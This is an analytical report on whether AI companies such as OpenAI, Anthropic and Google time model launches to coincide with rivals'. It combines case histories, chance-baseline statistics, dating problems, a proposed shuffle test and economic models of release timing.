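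Press reports give two dates for Carbon because Google launched it twice. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model* dates it to 28 October, when Google unveiled it and opened it to selected companies that defend against cyberattacks. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it, in a post on Google's blog dated 10 November at 16:00 UTC (8 a.m. in California). Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, describes the first launch as a limited preview and the second as a wider rollout.

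Which company seems to have responded to the other depends on which date counts as Carbon's launch. If it is the preview, Google launched 12 days before Anthropic, and Fable 5.2 could look like the response. If it is general availability, Google launched a day after Anthropic and appears to be the one responding. Counting previews for one company and general availability for another can produce nearly any sequence.

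The preview date has a good explanation that doesn't involve a rival. The Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported its quarterly results the same day, and a new model gives executives something to tell investors about. OpenAI also had a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at about that time. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks new models on his blog, had written about it by the end of 28 October.

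Google could not have improvised its wider rollout of Carbon on 10 November in response to Fable 5.2 either. That day it released Carbon in the Gemini app, Search and its programming tool Antigravity, and to paying developers. On 28 October, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had promised wider availability "soon". Google may still have picked the date after seeing Anthropic launch the day before.

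Anthropic had a strong reason of its own to launch on 9 November. FORSMILE's Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reported that the company began presenting its share offering to investors the next day. It could start those meetings with a new flagship model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon that week on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests.

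Rivals could also have wanted to disrupt Anthropic's share sale, since Google's rollout fell on the first day of the investor meetings and OpenAI's launch came the day before Anthropic set its share price. But FORSMILE reports that Google was one of seven companies that bought about $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. An investor has less to gain from disrupting the sale, though the people who schedule Gemini launches may not consider that. OpenAI was not among the reported buyers, but nobody has produced evidence that it considered the sale when choosing its launch date.

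OpenAI's launch shows that it was watching Anthropic. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol* (Riley, 2026) reported the release on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, at 5 per cent of the cost. To make that comparison, somebody had to run Fable 5.2 on the test and OpenAI had to add the result to its launch material, so it was probably still revising that material during those eight days. It could have done this for a launch date it had set in October, because adding a rival's score to a launch page takes much less time than preparing a model.

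The prices are better evidence than the dates that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens sent to Astra and $40 per million tokens it produced, the same as Anthropic charged for Fable 5.2. Both companies had cut these prices by 20 per cent, from $10 and $50. The match could be a coincidence of round numbers, but OpenAI had eight days to see Anthropic's new prices and a clear reason to match them.

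Google released Neon, its third Gemini model in nine days, a day after GPT-6.2 came out. Other companies had trouble avoiding Google's launches. Seven of the eight working days from 9 to 18 November were either the day of a Gemini launch or next to one. On the other, Monday the 16th, the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen4-Max. Reporters also connect launches that are much further apart. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) opened by noting that the April release came "just one week after" Anthropic's latest model. Four American companies had released 44 models that year by 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), so few launches could have been more than a week from a rival's.

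### Earlier cases that look deliberate

The earliest well-known case from the chatbot era resembles GPT-4o's. On Monday 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in a blog post. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. Google could have announced Bard at the search event it had already scheduled in Paris that Wednesday, but it chose to do so two days earlier.

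Google could have announced Bard on almost any day, because only a small group of testers could use it in February and the public had to wait until late March. That is a good reason to suspect that Google chose the date because of Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, boasted that week that Microsoft had made Google dance, but he was not involved in Google's decision, so the case remains at grade D.

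On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic opened its first Claude models to businesses that applied, and Google announced that developers would get access to its language model PaLM. A Microsoft manager in Germany had said publicly on 9 March that GPT-4 would arrive the following week. Anthropic or Google could have planned around that week, though the manager did not name the day. Without an account from inside any of the three companies, there is no way to tell which of them responded to another, if any did.

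The timing of Sora's announcement is more suspicious. On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could handle far more text and video at once than its predecessors. A few hours later, OpenAI showed short, realistic films made by Sora, a model that generates video from text. Altman invited people on X to suggest scenes and posted the results. At first, OpenAI gave access only to safety testers and a few artists, and it did not release Sora widely until December.

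OpenAI could therefore have shown the films on almost any day that winter. It chose a day when Google had just made a major announcement, and much of the public discussion that day turned to Sora. No public evidence shows why OpenAI chose that day.

OpenAI's December 2024 series shows how easily a busy schedule leads to same-day launches. The company announced something on each of the 12 working days from 5 to 20 December. Google released its first Gemini 2.0 model on the 11th, its video model Veo 2 on the 16th and an experimental reasoning model on the 19th. Each coincided with an OpenAI announcement. To avoid this, Google would have had to launch at a weekend or wait until the series ended.

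OpenAI could still have changed the order of its announcements in response to Google. On 12 December, for instance, it added live video from a phone's camera to ChatGPT's voice mode, a day after Google opened a similar feature to developers. If OpenAI swapped two days, that would be good evidence of counter-programming, but only the company's planning records could prove it.

### Contests and holidays

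Some launches come close together because the companies are responding to the same outside event. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google had experimental models that could solve five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest was held in Australia, and its closing ceremony was on Saturday 19 July. OpenAI announced its result early that morning, California time. Google announced its result on Monday, after the contest's official graders had certified it.

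Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that an organiser had asked the company to wait until after the closing ceremony and that it did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that Google held back its announcement because the organisers wanted official experts to verify the results and the students to have their moment first. Both statements are grade B, and each makes the speaker's company look considerate. They explain why neither company announced earlier in the week and why OpenAI chose such an odd hour.

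Rivalry may also have played a part. OpenAI announced its result almost as soon as it believed it was free to, without waiting for the official grading that Google obtained. If it suspected that Google had a similar result, it had good reason to hurry. The contest set the earliest acceptable time for an announcement, and competition may have determined how long each company waited after that. But any hurry affected only the announcement of a research result, since OpenAI said it would not release the model for many months.

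Chinese companies share a much larger deadline, the Lunar New Year holiday. Offices close for about a week and many employees travel home, so a team with a nearly finished model has good reason to release it before the break. People also have more time to try a new app during the holiday. In 2025 the new year began on 29 January. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January, and Moonshot AI released a competing model, Kimi k1.5, the same day. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a new version of its Doubao model on 22 January.

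In 2026 Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, 19 days later than in 2025, and the cluster of releases moved with it. Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba all released models between 11 and 16 February. Companies working to a shared deadline would produce this pattern. Rivalry could still play a part, since each company knows the others will want to launch before the holiday, but the shared deadline makes the bunching weak evidence that any of them was watching a particular competitor. R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, which is closer than the holiday alone requires, but two companies aiming for the last full working week before the break would share a day fairly often.

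Alibaba announced Qwen2.5-Max on Lunar New Year's Day, 29 January 2025, two days after American technology shares fell in response to DeepSeek's sudden popularity. It compared the new model directly with DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1. A company planning around the holiday would normally have launched a week earlier or waited until people were back at work, so the holiday explains this date much less well than it explains releases shortly before New Year. Alibaba was probably responding to DeepSeek, although this too is inferred from the date and the comparison, without any account from the people who chose to launch that day.

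## How many coinciding launches would chance produce?

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had ignored one another when choosing launch dates in 2026, they would have shared about three or four launch days by mid-November by chance. They shared at least four. The total is therefore not evidence that these companies time launches against each other, although a few of the shared days could easily have been deliberate.

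### The chance baseline

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, each launch several times in a period with D possible launch days. Any given Birch launch has a 1 in D chance of falling on the same day as any given Alder launch. If Alder has n₁ launch days and Birch has n₂, there are n₁ × n₂ such pairings, so the expected number of shared days is n₁ × n₂ / D. With more than two companies, we calculate this for each pair of companies and add the results.

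Amar Ujala counted 44 models for 2026, with 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Pairing each OpenAI launch with each Anthropic launch gives 14 × 12 = 168 pairs, and doing the same for all six combinations of companies gives 713. If launches were spread at random over the 230 weekdays from 1 January to 18 November, 713 / 230, or about 3.1, pairs would fall on the same day. If companies launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, there would be 138 possible days, and the expected number would rise to about 5.2.

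The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) lists the dates of 47 releases by eight companies between November 2022 and August 2025. Of these, 33 fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, nine on a Monday, three on a Friday and two at a weekend. If launches followed this pattern, two in the same week would fall on the same day about 21 per cent of the time. The figure would be 20 per cent if companies spread launches evenly over all five weekdays, and 33 per cent if they spread them evenly over only the middle three. OpenAI may favour fewer days than the other companies, since most of its 2026 launches fell on a Tuesday or Thursday.

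The expected number is an average, so we also need to know how much the actual number could vary by chance. When coincidences are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution approximates this well. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k shared days is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, λ is 168 / 230 = 0.73 if launches can fall on any weekday, which gives about a 4 per cent chance of three or more shared days. If launches fall on only three days a week, λ is 168 / 138 = 1.22 and the chance is about 12 per cent.

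### Launch days instead of models

These figures are too high because Amar Ujala counted models rather than launch days, and companies often release several models at once. OpenAI's 14 models include three versions of GPT-5.6 released on 9 July, two GPT-6 models from 22 September and two GPT-6.2 models from 17 November. OpenAI chose one date for each group. Counting each group once leaves about ten OpenAI launch days and reduces the total number of pairings from 713 to 593.

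| Companies | What is counted | Expected shared days, Monday to Friday | Expected shared days, Tuesday to Thursday | Known shared days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Models | 3.1 | 5.2 | – |
| All four | Launch days | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Models | 0.73 | 1.22 | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Launch days | 0.52 | 0.87 | 2 |

Merging any models that the other three companies released together would lower the expected numbers a little further. The rows for models have no observed figure because it would not be comparable with the expected number. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI released two models and Anthropic released one, which makes two coinciding pairs of models but only one shared day.

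The four known shared launch days are 5 February and 22 September (OpenAI and Anthropic), 9 July (OpenAI and Meta) and 2 September (Google and Meta). Chance alone would produce four or more about 26 per cent of the time if companies launched on all five weekdays, and 62 per cent of the time if they launched on only three, so four shared days is not surprising in either case.

There may have been one or two more coinciding launches. Google previewed Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, at about the time OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra. In the same month, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public within a week of Meta's release of its Muse Wonder models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. If both were exact matches, the total would be six, which would have a chance of about 5 per cent on the lower baseline and about 26 per cent on the higher one.

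OpenAI and Anthropic look slightly more suspicious. They shared two launch days, when chance would produce between 0.5 and 1 on average. But chance would still produce two or more between 10 and 22 per cent of the time. The report that Anthropic moved its launch by 15 minutes on 5 February is much better evidence of deliberate timing.

The calculation is also weak at detecting deliberate timing unless it is widespread. If OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen both of their shared launch days deliberately, and all other launches had fallen at random, the year's total of shared days would still look ordinary, because chance alone often produces four or five.

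### More releases mean many more coincidences

Companies release models far more often than they did in 2023. The best yearly figures come from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report that draws on an online tracker of ten major developers. It lists 21 releases in 2023 (one every 17.4 days on average), 55 in 2024 (one every 6.6 days), 84 in 2025 (one every 4.3 days) and 55 in the first seven months of 2026 (one every four days, or slightly less). Nobody at Keenable checked the report. Trackers may also miss minor models from earlier years, so the true growth could be somewhat slower.

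The number of chance coincidences grows much faster than the number of releases. If every company doubles its launches, there are four times as many ways to pair one company's launch with another's, so the expected number of shared days quadruples. The number of releases quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, which would multiply the expected number of shared days by 16. If the ten developers had each released the same number of models, and none had released two on the same day, chance would have produced about 0.8 shared days in 2023 and about 12 in 2025.

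Same-day launches would have gone from rare to monthly over those years even if every company had ignored its rivals' schedules. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that companies had begun to watch each other more closely.

The Keenable report also measures the gap between models that took the outright lead on one index of test results, averaged over five such models. This gap fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. So companies were releasing more models than ever in 2026, but new models took the lead less often than they had a few months earlier. A test of whether companies time their most important launches would have far fewer dates to work with than the yearly totals suggest.

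### Were there too many shared days in earlier years?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI companies' launches coincide more often than chance predicts. But economists have compiled lists of release dates to study how financial markets react to new models, and we can apply the same formula to those lists. Because the economists weren't looking for coincidences, they had no reason to favour models that launched close to a rival's.

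Björkegren's list has 47 releases over about 700 weekdays, which make 948 pairs of releases from different companies. By chance, about 1.4 of those pairs would fall on the same day. One did, on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude. Including launches one working day apart triples the expected number to about four, but the list contains only two such pairs. The second is OpenAI's o1 on 5 December 2024, followed by Meta's Llama 3.3 on the 6th. If anything, these companies launched beside each other slightly less often than expected by chance, though the difference is small enough that it could be chance too.

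A second list, in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), runs from spring 2024 to March 2026 and includes 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No two of these companies had releases on the same day. Chance would produce about 0.7 shared days on average, and none about half the time, so this result is unremarkable too.

The same authors list 39 releases by other developers, from Alibaba to xAI. These include two shared release days, compared with about 1.4 expected by chance. Amazon and Mistral both released models on 2 December 2025, and MiniMax and Zhipu did so on 12 February 2026. Both days have ordinary explanations. Amazon presented its models at its annual conference, and the two Chinese companies were launching just before Lunar New Year.

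These results count against the idea that large AI companies routinely launch on the same day as a rival. They are much less informative about whether companies do it occasionally, because both lists omit most of the suspicious cases. Borri and colleagues include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released minutes later. Björkegren includes Gemini 1.5 Pro but not the video model Sora, and DeepSeek-R1 but not Moonshot, whose Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day.

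Björkegren's list does not show even the GPT-4o launch as coinciding with a Google release. He dates the model to 13 May 2024 but has no Google release that week. Borri and colleagues do list one, Gemini 1.5 Flash on 14 May, so in their data OpenAI and Google launched a day apart. Most of what Google presented at its conference was not a new model. A list restricted to models will miss launches timed against a conference, a demonstration or a product.

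### Why the cases that people notice mislead

People usually notice a striking coincidence and then ask how likely it was, without counting the many days on which nothing matched. The twelve cases in the previous section's table were included because their dates were close, so they can't serve as the observed number of coinciding launches.

Ending the count on the day of a coincidence is a less obvious form of the same mistake. Sullivan wrote about the pace of releases when OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 22 September 2026, and counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI so far that year. Over the 189 weekdays up to that date, chance would produce about 0.25 shared launch days. If his flagships include the pair from 5 February, the companies shared two, which has a probability of about 3 per cent. Extending the count to mid-November and including smaller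 models raises the probability to 10 per cent. Part of the difference comes from his stricter definition of a release, but the 3 per cent figure is also lower because his count ends on the day that made the subject newsworthy.

Some launches will almost inevitably coincide if the window for counting them is wide or vague. Given the four companies' launch days in 2026, chance alone would produce about eight pairs of launches within one working day of each other, and about 13 pairs in the same Monday-to-Friday week. A single OpenAI launch would have a nearly even chance of falling in the same week as a launch by one of the other three. That chance rises to about three in four if the window is five working days on either side. Reports that a company launched "a week after" a rival are therefore almost no evidence of intent.

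Aksu TV Haber (2026), a Turkish local news site, wrote that seven big models had come out in the week of 14–20 February 2026 and that this was no coincidence. It named seven language models but dated one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, to 5 February. Borri and colleagues date two more, from MiniMax and Zhipu, to 12 February. That leaves four that came out that week, and two of those were Chinese models released just before Lunar New Year.

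The number of coinciding launches depends just as much on what counts as a launch. News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026) described a burst of activity in "roughly 72 hours" in July. The article included new models from OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, but also an Anthropic feature that summarises a user's habits and the departures of two senior people from OpenAI. Almost any three days in 2026 would look busy by that standard.

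The count for OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on what qualifies as a launch. If OpenAI's new ChatGPT interface on 7 October qualifies, the two companies shared three launch days in 2026, and the probability of this happening by chance falls to between 2 and 6 per cent. But counting that interface means counting every other interface, application and feature from both companies too. If each company launched something on 40 days of the year to mid-November, chance would produce about seven shared days. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Google announced a workplace agent on 8 October, so a broad definition would also add a third company to the cluster.

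Companies can also launch on the same day because they share a calendar, without any rivalry. The simple formula ignores this because it treats every weekday as equally likely. Launches also became more frequent during 2026. According to Amar Ujala, the four companies released 12 of their 44 models in the six weeks from 7 October, more than twice the rate of the preceding nine months. If all four companies sped up this much, the expected number of shared days would be about a sixth higher than under the formula.

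### Which date is the launch date?

A test of same-day launches needs dates accurate to the day, and the available lists often disagree. Björkegren dates Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20 June 2024, DeepSeek-V3 to 26 December 2024 and Grok 3 to 19 February 2025, while Borri and colleagues give 21 June, 27 December and 17 February. Both date Gemini 2.5 to 25 March 2025, but the research organisation Epoch AI gives 31 March for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

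A one-day error in a launch date can hide a coincidence or create a false one. Evertune's *AI Model Release Dashboard*, a marketing company's tracker, dates Claude Opus 4.6 to 4 February 2026, a day before its release. Anyone who combined that date with the correct one for GPT-5.3-Codex would miss the best-documented same-day launch of the year. The tracker also dates Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one day early, which suggests a systematic error, such as one in time zones. If every date in a list is off by the same amount, the same launches still coincide, so mixing dates from several lists is riskier than using one imperfect list.

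A single release date has also changed the results of other research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measures how far the models tested in academic papers fall behind better models from the same family released within 90 days of them. GPT-4's official release date turned out to be 91 days from its sibling's, just outside that window. Correcting the date lowered the typical gap from about 12.6 to 8.5 points on Epoch's capabilities index.

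Some models have more than one possible launch date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording separate dates for a model's announcement, its availability online, the publication of its weights (the numbers that let others run a copy), and its use by particular groups. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was available online when it was announced in July 2026, but its weights came out 11 days later. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced.

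For closed models, the launch can usually be dated from the announcement, the limited preview or general availability. Amar Ujala included Gemini 4 Argon among the models released from 7 October, although Google had announced it on 30 September, so the newspaper seems to have used the date of public release. The same rule dates Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, which removes its possible match with GPT-6.1 Terra on 28 October. A researcher who studies counter-programming might prefer announcement dates, since companies can move those most easily. Whichever rule researchers use, they need to choose it before looking for matches and apply it to every company.

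### A better test

A better test would keep each company's launch habits and remove only the connection between different companies' timing. A researcher would move each of a company's launch days to a random date in the same quarter, on the same day of the week. Alder's launch on Tuesday 10 March, for instance, could land on any Tuesday from January to March. This preserves how often each company launches in each quarter and which weekdays it prefers. It also preserves busy and quiet seasons, as long as they last for months.

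After each shuffle, the researcher would calculate the average gap between each launch and the nearest launch by a rival. Repeating this thousands of times would show how small the average gap tends to be when companies ignore each other. If only 1 per cent of the shuffled calendars had launches as close together as the real one, companies would probably be responding to each other or to some shared event that lasts less than a quarter. The average gap is a better measure than the number of shared launch days because it also takes account of launches a day or two apart, and so makes more use of a small number of dates.

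Part of this test could use the method in Björkegren's paper. To check whether bond yields moved around model releases, he compared the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of random placebo dates. He drew some sets from all business days and others from the pooled release dates. Neither method would preserve each company's own season and weekday, so a test of launch timing would need the stricter shuffle.

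Some dates still need special treatment. A company can't easily move a launch at its own conference, so the researcher should leave it in place and shuffle only the rivals' dates. Chinese releases before Lunar New Year should be shuffled within a narrower range than a quarter, or clustering caused by the holiday will look like coordination. The shuffle can also put two launches by one company unrealistically close together. Moving a company's whole calendar by a random number of weeks would keep the gaps between its launches, but would preserve seasonal patterns less well. The result would be easier to trust if both methods gave the same answer.

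If launches were unusually close together, the researcher could then look at their order. They would count how often company B launched within five working days after company A, and how often the reverse happened. If neither company responds to the other, the two counts should be about equal, even if one launches far more often. A strong imbalance would suggest that one company follows the other.

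This would need several years of data. At their 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would have only about five such pairs by mid-November. Even with ten pairs, a split of at least eight to two in either direction would happen by chance about one time in nine, so the researcher would want a split of about nine to one. Ordering launches on the same day would require their exact times.

The order of launches can also mislead when a company tries to go first. OpenAI presented GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, so a simple count would record Google as following OpenAI, although evidence from Fortune's sources suggests OpenAI was reacting to Google. The researcher would therefore have to separate events with dates announced in advance from surprise launches. For a conference with a published date, the researcher would compare how often launches fall in the days just before it with how often they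 fall on ordinary days in the same quarter.

The most promising source of release dates is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the policy research centre GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. To measure how often companies delayed models in Europe, the researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its US release. They found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

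Researchers studying launch timing could use American dates throughout to avoid mixing markets. The difference between American and EU dates matters most for Meta, which delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. Researchers would also have to choose whether to date a launch from when the model appears in an application or from when developers can use it. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, European developers got it at the same time as Americans, but European users of the web application waited another 71 days. The problem has since become smaller, as GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market from January to May 2026.

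GovAI's dataset is much more inclusive than the others. The tracker behind the Keenable report has 116 releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over roughly the same eight years, so even with Meta added, GovAI's 375 must include many smaller models and variants. A researcher would have to group models released together into launch days and decide in advance which were important enough to include. The dataset ends in May 2026, before three of that year's four known shared days. That helps a first test, because the launches that made people suspicious could not influence the result. The researcher could then apply the same rules to the launches since June.

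## Why launch beside a rival, and does it work?

A company that launches beside a rival may hope to win press attention, keep the rival from topping a ranking, stop its own customers from switching, or reassure its investors and staff. The available evidence suggests that a launch takes few users from rivals in its first weeks. Companies could still have good reason to time a launch to match a rival's, because moving a finished launch by a day has little downside.

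### What a company could gain

Reporters can cover only so many AI stories in a day, so a second launch can take coverage from the first. A company that wants this attention would launch on the same day as its rival or just before. It would need something striking to show, but the product wouldn't have to be available yet. OpenAI's GPT-4o demonstration and its Sora films both fit this pattern. But nobody seems to have measured whether a same-day launch reduces coverage of the rival.

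A company can also deny a rival even a day as the undisputed leader in the rankings by releasing a better model within hours of the rival's. Outsiders have to be able to test the model at once, so a demonstration wouldn't work. The company with the higher-scoring model has the most reason to do this, and it loses little by going second.

A company worried about losing customers would respond to a rival's launch with a comparable product or a lower price. In spring 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch when another took the lead. This gives the company a reason to respond quickly, but businesses take time to test a new model and sign a contract, so a response within a week or two would usually be soon enough.

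Investors also watch who is ahead. Axios noted that Anthropic had reached its year-end revenue target eight months early, while OpenAI had reportedly missed internal targets for revenue and users. A company that investors doubt has more to gain from responding quickly to a rival's launch, though it would care as much about its own funding rounds and quarterly results as about the rival's launch date. Staff who own shares or receive job offers from competitors may need similar reassurance, but there is little public evidence of this.

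One launch can serve all these purposes, so naming the motive for a particular launch is usually guesswork. The product can rule some motives out. For example, OpenAI could not have used Sora to keep customers in February 2024, because customers could not use it until December.

### Why film studios keep their distance

Economists have studied release dates closely in the film industry. Belleflamme and Paolini explain that studios compete little on price and that demand is seasonal, so the release date is a major strategic choice. Studios want the weekends when audiences are largest, but films that open on the same weekend split the audience. Krider and Weinberg (1998) modelled two films competing within a single season and found that one may do better by opening later.

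Film distributors don't seem to space their releases far enough apart. Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, estimated a model of how American distributors choose release dates and found that they bunch films too closely around big holiday weekends. In the model, moving some of these films by a week or two would increase box office revenue.

The business school CKGSB published a rough estimate of how much box office share a film loses by opening close to a rival, based on two family films, *The Lorax* and *Ice Age*, in 46 countries outside the United States. In countries where they opened within a month of each other, each film's share of the opening weekend's box office was about five percentage points lower than in countries where they opened further apart. Other differences between the two groups of countries may explain part of the gap.

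Belleflamme (2015) compares choosing a film's release date to a game of chicken, in which every studio wants the best weekend and hopes the others will give way. Some studios announce a date long in advance to make rivals yield. Viard adds that a studio can make its commitment to a date believable by advertising it heavily, because it can't recover that money if it moves the film. In 2014 a studio with a Batman and Superman film conceded that releasing two huge superhero films on one day made little sense. It refused to change its date at first, but eventually moved the film to a date six weeks earlier.

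By the film industry's logic, OpenAI should have avoided launching near 14 May 2024, the date Google had announced well in advance for its conference. That logic therefore doesn't explain why a company would launch beside a rival.

AI launches differ from film openings in at least two ways that could give a company reason to launch beside a rival. A film earns much of its money in its first weeks, while an AI company sells access to a model for months, so a poor opening day matters less. Buyers also compare AI models on the same tests, often within hours. Launching beside a rival encourages that comparison when the most people are paying attention, which helps the company with the better product.

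### When the same day pays

Suppose Alder launches a model on Tuesday. Birch also has a finished model and can release it that day or a week later. If Birch launches on Tuesday, more people will look at its model, but they will judge it against Alder's. The table gives invented figures for Birch's new subscribers.

| Birch's launch | Its model compares well | Its model compares badly |
|---|---|---|
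| Same day as Alder | 36,000 | 6,000 |
| A week later | 24,000 | 16,000 |

Compared with waiting until the following week, launching on Tuesday brings Birch 12,000 more subscribers if its model compares well and 10,000 fewer if it doesn't. Birch should therefore choose Tuesday only if it thinks the chance of a good comparison is above 10 / (10 + 12), or about 45 per cent. If the chance is even, Tuesday brings 21,000 subscribers on average and the following week 20,000, so the date makes little difference.

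Birch does much better if it can see Alder's results before deciding. It can launch on Tuesday afternoon if its model is better than Alder's and wait a week if it is worse, which brings an average of (36,000 + 16,000) / 2 = 26,000 subscribers. Most of the benefit comes from deciding late, and to do that Birch must hold back a model and have staff ready to launch it at short notice.

This also makes same-day launches look more effective than they are. Companies whose models compare badly will quietly wait, so models launched a few hours after a rival's will tend to be strong ones that would have sold well on any day.

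### Preemption

The example assumes that Birch has finished its model. A preemption game is about the earlier decision to stop improving a product and release it. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole set out the standard version in 1985, for companies deciding when to adopt a new technology that gets cheaper over time. Each company would like to wait for a lower price but also wants to adopt first. If the advantage of going first is large enough, one company adopts so early that it does no better than the one that follows.

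Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this game to two AI developers. The preprint has not been through peer review, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete. Both companies start work at the same time, each releases one model, and quality rises predictably with development time, by less and less. A company that releases at time t earns:

profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

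Here q(t) is the model's quality, v is what customers will pay for that quality, r is the rate at which delay reduces the value of profits, and s is the company's share of the market. The first company to release gets the larger share, α, because customers find it hard to switch afterwards. The second gets 1 − α, and companies that release together get half each.

In Qi's numerical example, α is 70 per cent, r is 0.1, and quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t), which approaches a maximum of 1. A company with no rival would release after 2.4 units of time, when quality has reached 91 per cent of its maximum. If a company with a rival waited that long, the rival could release slightly earlier and take 70 per cent of the market. The incentive to go earlier disappears only at 0.38 units of time, when leading and following are equally profitable and quality is about 32 per cent of its maximum.

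Qi concludes that both companies release at that moment, so launches should cluster, but the payoffs in the example don't support this. If both released at 0.38, each would earn about 0.15, whereas a company that let its rival go first and waited until 2.4 would earn about 0.21. The second company should therefore wait, which would put the launches far apart. Qi reaches a similar result for companies that develop at different speeds, where the faster one releases early and the slower one follows at the date that suits it best.

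The preprint offers examples but no statistical test. Qi counts GPT-4 in March 2023, Gemini in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024 as early evidence of clustering, although they came out months apart. A better example is November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models. Qi describes this as four releases within six days, but the dates in the preprint run from the 12th to the 24th. Developers released a model every 4.3 days on average that year, so about three releases between those dates would have been ordinary, though these four were all important.

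Preemption is therefore a better theory of release racing than of counter-programming. It explains why a company might give up months of improvement to launch first, but a company that moves the launch of a finished product from Thursday to Monday gives up almost nothing. The theory also depends on early customers staying. If they can easily leave when a better model appears, α is close to one half and a company has little reason to hurry.

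### Announcing early to hold customers

A company that has nothing ready can announce a product in advance and ask its customers to wait. Suppose one of Alder's customers would save $100,000 a year by moving to Birch, and switching would cost $40,000, so the move is worthwhile. If Alder then promises the same saving in two months, and the customer believes it, switching now would save only about $17,000 over those two months. That is less than the cost of switching, so the customer stays.

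This predicts that companies with many customers will announce products that aren't yet available, either soon after a rival's launch or just before one they expect. Google's announcement of Bard in February 2023, when only a few testers could use it, fits this prediction. But announcing early shows rivals what is coming, and people may stop buying the company's current product while they wait for the next. The tactic also stops working if the company keeps missing its promised dates.

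Qi suggests another reason to reveal a model early. A developer with a very good model can safely publish the model's results before opening it to customers, while a developer with a weak one would rather not draw attention to its quality. An early announcement could therefore signal confidence, but outsiders who don't know how good the model is would struggle to tell confidence from an attempt to stall customers.

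### Long waits without a rival

A company could also release models in bursts, with long gaps between them, even if no competitor influenced it. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a single company whose technical standing and reputation rise and fall partly at random. The company can release a cheap update that is easy to reverse or a more expensive new system that it can't reverse. Each release has a fixed cost, so small changes in the company's position don't justify one.

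In Buhai's model, the company does best to wait until its position reaches one of two thresholds, much as a shop reorders stock only when supplies fall to a set level. It releases an update when its position falls to the lower threshold and a new system when its position rises to the upper one. This policy produces long quiet periods, small updates and rare large releases.

The company also chooses how often to publish test results and other information, and Buhai predicts that it will publish less just before a major release. If so, a quiet month before a flagship launch isn't evidence that the company was holding the model back for a rival's event.

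Buhai assumes that the company tells the public when it is going quiet, and that a buyer adopts its product once public opinion of it is high enough. The paper proposes ways to test its predictions using companies' release notes and safety documents, but reports no results. The model doesn't include a rival that chooses launch dates, so it can't explain why two companies would launch on the same day. It does show that an irregular release schedule can arise without a race.

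### Do launches take users from rivals?

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* provides the broadest evidence on consumers. It is a 2026 working paper by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, academics at McGill University, the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California. The consultancy Charles River Associates hosts it on its website. The paper uses the research firm Sensor Tower's estimates of phone app use for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, and compares the 30 days before and after each of 15 launches.

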